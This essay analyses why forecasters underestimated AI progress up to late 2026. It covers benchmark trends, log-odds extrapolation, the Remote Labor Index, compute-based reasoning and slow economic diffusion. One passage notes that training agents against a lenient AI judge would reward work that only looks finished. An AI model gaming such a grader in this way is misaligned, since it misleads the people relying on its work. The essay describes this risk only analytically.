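The overall pace depends on which predictions are averaged. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the project said that the score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low mostly because the project had revised its estimate of the initial speedup, and much less because the speedup had grown slowly. The reply also said that revenue was ahead of the scenario and company valuations were about on track. An overall pace of 80% is an average of measures like these, some of which are moving faster than that and some slower.

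Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the economy as a whole have been right so far. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. Two years of ordinary GDP and employment figures are weak evidence of foresight, because a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate. LEAP's experts made a riskier prediction. Their median forecast was that white-collar jobs would grow 2% from January 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if recent growth continued.

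### Why so many errors leaned the same way

Todd gives two main reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Todd often hedged sensibly by forecasting a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster rate continued. Second, Todd had judged low benchmark scores in percentage points instead of log-odds, and so underrated gains such as a rise from 2% to 4%. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

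The three median forecasts for FrontierMath from LEAP's experts imply log-odds gains of about 0.9 units a year in 2025, 0.5 in 2026 and 2027, and 0.3 after that, so the typical expert expected progress to slow down twice. Some experts said so in their written reasons. A common view among Murphy and colleagues' less optimistic participants was that the fastest progress had passed and the curve would soon flatten.

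Others expected particular obstacles. Some thought people had written too little high-quality mathematics for models to learn from. One mathematician doubted that a system built on linguistic patterns could ever have the creativity that advanced mathematics requires. Another participant didn't think AI companies were focused on mathematics at all. Optimists looking at the same benchmark replied that answers in mathematics are easy to check, so reinforcement learning could supply the missing data. They turned out to be right, and the supply of human-written proofs did not limit progress as some forecasters had expected.

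AI Digest's participants made forecasts for Cybench that were 20 points too low, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons. Many participants judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Many also expected companies to withhold high scores, since these would suggest that a model was dangerous and bring unwelcome attention.

Several forecasts were too low because they started from out-of-date information, which nearly always has this effect when a quantity is rising quickly. The starting figure of $4.7 billion in AI Digest's revenue question used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the out-of-date figure. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been $21.8 billion, which would have closed two fifths of the gap between the forecast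 and the actual result. Growth of 4.8 times in one year accounts for the rest. LEAP's time-horizon question had a similar problem, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened but METR had not yet published its result.

An outdated baseline can make forecasters seem to have underestimated growth when they overestimated it. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual share was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown participants a baseline of 2%, so the panelists expected use to double. That baseline came from an early version of a study whose later version put the share at about 4.1% in November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same revised method, use grew by only 39%, and the panelists overestimated its growth even though they underestimated its level.

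Superforecasters may also have been too cautious about AI because they earned their reputations on questions about world events, where bold predictions of change are usually wrong. The tournament's results fit this explanation, since assuming no change worked well across the full set of questions but would have failed badly on AI benchmarks. However, the superforecasters' median forecasts in 2026 were as high as the experts' on time horizons, and they expected an eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did, so either they have become less cautious or the experts now share their caution.

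### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the error

People who write forecasting questions need a number that someone will publish, which benchmarks provide. They also tend to choose benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, because otherwise there would be nothing to predict. A score of 19% on FrontierMath, for example, had much more room to rise than to fall. Companies also have a reason to work on a benchmark once it becomes well known. Forecasters therefore have more chances to guess too low on a list of benchmark questions than on a representative list of questions about AI.

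Naam's comparison with work inside companies shows how much the choice can matter. The experts' forecast of a 3.4-hour horizon on METR's benchmark was too low, at about an eighth of the horizon that Naam reconstructed for September. But it was about 17 times as long as the 12-minute horizon that Naam derived from tasks OpenAI's own researchers delegated, so an employer who used it to plan real work at OpenAI would have been far too optimistic.

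Naam calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. The AI Futures Project compared its scenario mostly with benchmarks and company finances, and found that progress was slightly behind it. The scenario's later events depend on agents doing research on their own. Internal results are better evidence of that than test scores, although impossible tasks and expert timings cause problems for them.

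Benchmarks can't account for the whole error, though. Forecasters were about as wrong on revenue, which isn't a test that companies can train a model to pass. They were also wrong about the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians chose in 2000 for its importance, not as a measure of AI. In its account of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the rate sceptics predict. The revenue figures are the best evidence against his claim about usefulness, and the GDP figures are the best evidence for it.

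Todd's choice of period also favours the conclusion. The 18 months before October 2026 ended with the most surprising mathematical results in the history of AI, which presumably prompted the review. A 2023 review of the 2016 survey reached a different verdict. It is fair to conclude that forecasters have underestimated how fast models would improve at tasks with checkable answers since about 2021, and by a wide margin since mid-2025. They have no comparable record of underestimating how soon AI would change the rest of the economy.

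### How views moved in November 2026

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, tracked when three contributors to *AI 2027* expected an AI that could do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. During 2025 all three moved to later dates. In early 2026 two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved to earlier dates. We would expect people responding to mixed news to revise in both directions, whereas a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that each was too small.

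LEAP's panelists changed their forecasts less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. That spring, their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much.

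By November, several well-known observers had come to expect superintelligent AI far sooner. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that some experts thought it might arrive as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

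Many of the forecasts above were lower because they assumed that models can't produce new ideas. Models' results in mathematics are a good reason to abandon that assumption, but they are weaker evidence about fields where answers are slow or hard to check, which include much of AI research.

Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The benchmark surprises of 2026 do not refute this position, because Erdil has disagreed with forecasters such as Lifland mainly about what high scores imply for the rest of the economy. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those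 who expected it sooner.

Erdil's date for full automation, 2040, is ten years earlier than the median date LEAP's experts gave for AGI in the spring, although full automation is, if anything, the more demanding milestone. People who follow the field closely now consider even 2040 a cautious forecast.

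## How to forecast from training as well as from results

Most forecasts of AI's abilities use one of two methods, which Erdil compared in March 2025. The first, extrapolation, is to measure what models can do and how fast that has changed, then extend the trend. The second is to start from a task and ask how much data and computation a machine would need to learn it, and what way of scoring its attempts. Erdil trusts extrapolation to predict how fast models will improve at tasks they already do passably, but prefers reasoning from the task for those they do very badly or not at all.

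### Where extrapolation goes wrong

Like Andrew Ng's 2016 table, which omitted all the abilities that stood out by 2025, several forecasts in economics assumed that future AI would be a better version of present AI. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years towards human-level ability, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that the rest would take a century or longer. Frey and Osborne judged in 2013 that a computer's abilities ultimately depended on a programmer writing down rules for every contingency. Later in the decade, an influential book described AI systems as "prediction machines", which fairly described the systems of the time.

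Erdil finds the same assumption in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate starts from research suggesting that language models could affect about 20% of US work, measured by wages. Another study, of computer vision, suggested that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of such work. Acemoglu assumed a 30% saving on labour, and labour is about half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 15%. Erdil's rough version of the calculation is:

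0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models. The objection is that the 20% will not stay fixed for ten years. If AI could eventually affect half of all work, and automation were worth its cost for 60% of that, the same formula would give 5.3%. Those two inputs are made up, but the assumption that neither figure will change is, in effect, made up too.

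### Reasoning from what a task demands

Erdil treats the human brain as proof that a machine with limited resources could do the tasks AI can't yet do. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning everything they know took about 10²⁴ operations. Developers already have that much computation and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees, but they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

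Evolution found such an algorithm, and Erdil estimates that its search took at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers have so far used perhaps 10³⁰ at most. Suppose the amount they need is equally likely to fall anywhere between these figures on a logarithmic scale, and their cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030. They would then cover three of the 15 remaining factors of ten, which gives them a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by that date. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, but argues that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

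The result depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody knows well. With a limit of 10³⁸, the chance would be 38% before halving. The method is therefore a poor way to choose a date. But Ray Kurzweil used a similar calculation in 1999 to predict human-level AI in 2029, which now looks much more accurate than Hanson's forecast of a century.

Reasoning from the task is better at predicting which abilities will come early. One of the studies behind Acemoglu's estimate treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that work would be hard to automate with language models. Erdil argued the opposite, on the grounds that people evolved to see and move very efficiently but were under no such pressure to reason scientifically. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that argument well. But the abilities that come later may not take much longer. On RoboDojo Sim, a test of robot control in simulation,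 Anthropic reports 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for its successor.

### An eight-hour horizon that came six months late

Knowing how developers train models can also lead a forecaster to expect too much too soon. At the start of 2025, companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning on programming tasks with checkable results. Ryan Greenblatt thought there was a reasonably compelling case that this would produce very fast progress, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but GPT-5's horizon was only two hours 17 minutes.

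Greenblatt responded by lowering the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He now expected horizons to double every 170 days for the next two years, partly because the 2025 speedup could have been a single jump when o3 came out. A reader asked whether he was inferring too much from one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to match its competitors as cheaply as possible.

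The reader had a point. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so models probably passed eight hours only six months after the date Greenblatt had considered, though the estimate's lower limit of 5.3 hours leaves some doubt. The more cautious trend that replaced this argument from training, doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's horizon, gives about 11 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and a 40-hour working week only in July 2027. METR's November results, from a newer set of tasks, already put Astra at about a working week, so the trend was about ten months too late.

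The episode shows why forecasters can't simply prefer reasoning from training to reasoning from results. Greenblatt was right that more reinforcement learning would help with checkable programming tasks, but that argument didn't include a rate of improvement. Forecasters had to estimate the rate from measurements, and in August 2025 the measurements were compatible with several rates.

### A worked forecast: the Remote Labor Index

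*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects to test whether high benchmark scores translate into paid work. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and each includes a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5%.

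Seven months earlier, Erdil had noted that nobody had a good test of remote work. Erdil thought models would do very badly on one, and that a straight line through their scores might put success decades or even centuries away. That is roughly what happened. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 4.17%, and a line through the two scores would not reach 90% until 2043.

By June there was much more to go on. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month. Suppose a forecaster used only the scores from October and June, eight months apart, to predict the best score in November 2026, five months later. In percentage points, the gain was 13.3, or 1.66 a month:

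2.5 + 13 × 1.66 = 24.1%

In log-odds, the score rose from −3.664 to −1.673, or 0.2488 a month:

−3.664 + 13 × 0.2488 = −0.43, which is a score of 39.4%

Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. The line in percentages was 17.2 points too low, and the line in log-odds was 1.9 points too low.

This is easy to overinterpret. The table repeats the exercise from two other dates, and each line runs from the original 2.5% through the best score of any model then available. The October row uses Opus 5.5's 21.3%.

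| Latest score used | Forecast in percentages | Error | Forecast in log-odds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026: 4.17% | 7.9% | 33.4 points too low | 12.5% | 28.8 points too low |
| June 2026: 15.8% | 24.1% | 17.2 points too low | 39.4% | 1.9 points too low |
| October 2026: 21.3% | 22.9% | 18.4 points too low | 24.8% | 16.5 points too low |

The log-odds forecast was better every time, but it was good only in June. The October forecast used the newest score and covered only one month, but it missed by 16.5 points because Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the best score in a single release.

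The starting point is uncertain too, because six successes in 240 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 5%. With those two rates, the June calculation gives log-odds forecasts of 54% and 29%, while the forecast in percentages stays between 23% and 25%. The log-odds forecast is far more sensitive to errors in very low scores, but only its range includes the actual result.

The June score was also provisional at first. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 when the evaluators had results for only 218 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures gave a score of 14.6%, which would have lowered the log-odds forecast to 36%.

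Some of the improvement came from changes to the testing. The original tests allowed an agent to spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. It introduced these changes along with the new models, so the scores can't show how much each contributed. Forecasting the index therefore also requires forecasting the testers' budgets.

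If both lines from October 2025 through November 2026 are extended to November 2027, the line in percentages gives a forecast of 77% and the line in log-odds gives 94%. The 94% forecast assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%. Even a skilled freelancer would sometimes do worse than the professional who did the original job, so human-level work may correspond to a much lower score. A score for a second group of freelancers would help settle where the curve should flatten, but nobody has published one.

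A trend from one kind of work can be useless for another. Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's mostly software tasks. Half of the index's projects took a person 11.5 hours or less, so a forecaster who applied that horizon directly would have expected the model to pass on roughly half of all the projects, but it passed on one in 24. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, so a time horizon does not describe these results. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly.

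### Why people misjudge exponential growth

Even with the right trend, people are bad at extending exponential growth in their heads. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 people in March 2020, nearly all students at Swiss universities and none in science or engineering. They imagined a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have in 30 days. One group read the daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time. Both also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the disease from a faster rate to a slower one.

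| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given a growth rate | Median answer, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing from 26% to 9% | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Stating a doubling time reduced the bias considerably but did not remove it. On the fast-growth question, the share of people who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%. Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it, since more than four in five participants in each group believed that most of the others had guessed too low.

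Someone who read the 26% rate and simply added 26% of the original 974 cases every day would get about 8,600 cases. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to that than to a million. Making the same mistake with METR's figures would produce a severe underestimate. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21% a month. Over two years, adding 21% of the starting horizon each month makes it six times as long, but compounding makes it about 100 times as long. A forecaster also needs to get the rate right, because a doubling time of seven months, the rate implied by the LEAP experts' low forecast for 2026, would make the horizon only 11 times as long over the same period.

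The students had no reason to doubt that the growth would continue for 30 days, but a forecaster of AI has reason to doubt that the doublings will continue. Taking the logarithm of the horizon simplifies the arithmetic but does not show how long they will last.

### Questions to ask about a task

Before extending a trend, a forecaster can ask whether someone or something can check attempts at the task easily and accurately. If so, developers can use reinforcement learning and collect good solutions. The forecaster can then ask whether the model already succeeds sometimes, because under a pass-or-fail reward it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it never succeeds, a flat trend is nearly useless for predicting later progress, and the forecaster should look for partial progress or for ways to make the task easier at first.

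Developers also need a reason to work on the task. Scores don't rise evenly with every release. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored only 1.25% on the Remote Labor Index, below several older systems. Its developers might have had different priorities, or the model might have been a poor match for the testing software. The last two questions are how reliable the work must be before anyone can use it, and how long it takes to turn a good result into a product people rely on.

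The table applies the questions to two jobs. One is putting a published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The other, from the Remote Labor Index, is turning a scanned plan, photographs and measurements into an accurate floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

| Question | Formalising a proof | Planning a bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempts be checked? | Yes, by a proof checker, once a person confirms that the formal statement is the right one | Only by someone who opens the files and inspects the design |
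| Is success above zero? | Yes, including Fermat's Last Theorem | Not at professional standard in June 2026, though floor plans were getting more accurate |
| Do developers have a reason to prioritise it? | Yes, for publicity and training data | Probably, since Anthropic advertises 3D design |
| How reliable must it be? | Not very, because a failed attempt does no harm | Very, because a wrong measurement can ruin building work |
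| How long from result to product? | Short | Longer, because clients change their minds and sites differ from plans |

For proofs, nearly every answer favours fast progress and quick use. The main difficulty is checking that the formal statement means the same thing as the written theorem. *The Order We Assumed* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a team led from Cambridge took about two weeks to find a mismatch between the written and computer-checked versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A developer that formalises thousands of papers will need people, or a very good second check, to confirm that each file proves the theorem in the paper.

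The bathroom design is harder to forecast because checking it takes much of the skill needed to produce it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the whole index. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer might still use one to choose between attempts, but training against that judge would reward work that only looks finished.

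Becoming reliable would take agents more time. If the log-odds of the best score on the whole index keep rising at their pace since October 2025, the score would go from 41.3% to 99% in about 19 months, or by the middle of 2028. A project that agents find harder than average would take longer. An agent can also do most of a job without doing it acceptably. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models earned 65% of the available marks on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

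In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go with real usefulness, but point out that its projects are well defined and largely self-contained. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, which a real bathroom designer does throughout a project, so even a very high score would not show that a model can do the whole job.

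### Skills that AI may not need first

The five questions treat each task separately, while many forecasts arrange abilities in a sequence. In February 2026, Zinner forecast a series of milestones toward artificial general intelligence, and by November doubted that all of them were necessary. People learn to do research in a certain order, but a model may reach the same result in a different way.

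Zinner's best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November, after working on it with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and others checked it before anyone had written a conventional proof. Alpöge supplied the approach but admits he has "little mastery" of a branch of mathematics that the argument uses. A forecaster who assumed that mathematicians must understand a proof before they can show that it is correct would have expected this result later than it came.

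Including unnecessary steps can make a forecast much too pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks an advance requires four earlier skills, each with an independent 60% chance of arriving by 2028. The chance of having all four by then is 13%. If only two are necessary, the chance is 36%. Before multiplying, it helps to ask whether the task itself requires each skill or people just happen to learn it first.

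This should make forecasters less certain, but it doesn't always justify earlier dates. They can leave out necessary steps as easily as they include unnecessary ones. Mathematics also has proof checkers, which let others confirm Alpöge's result without following the argument, whereas a drug company can't skip a clinical trial in the same way.

### From ability to widespread use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the slowest stage comes after a model can do a task. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Companies have to reorganise work, staff have to learn new habits, and regulators have to decide what to allow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines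 around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to a different part of Acemoglu's formula from Erdil's. Erdil expects the share of work that AI can do to grow far beyond 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons why organisations may be slow to use AI even for work it can do. Both could be right, in which case models would keep surpassing forecasts of their abilities while GDP growth stayed ordinary for years.

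SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million contracts on the freelance site Upwork, from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one. This evidence doesn't support forecasts of a sudden collapse in demand or of a long delay before any effect.

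At the end of that period, the best agent could complete only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. A chatbot that does part of a job may therefore be enough to make customers hire less or pay less, even if no agent can do the whole job. Demand for other work can also grow. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, though both companies have a commercial interest in that finding.

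The case for slow diffusion is weakest where the developer is also the user. Anthropic doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new factory to give its engineers a better coding agent, and Claude already writes much of their code. AI could therefore speed up AI research years before it changes how hospitals or building firms work. A forecaster who judged the pace of AI research by changes in the wider economy would notice such a speedup late.
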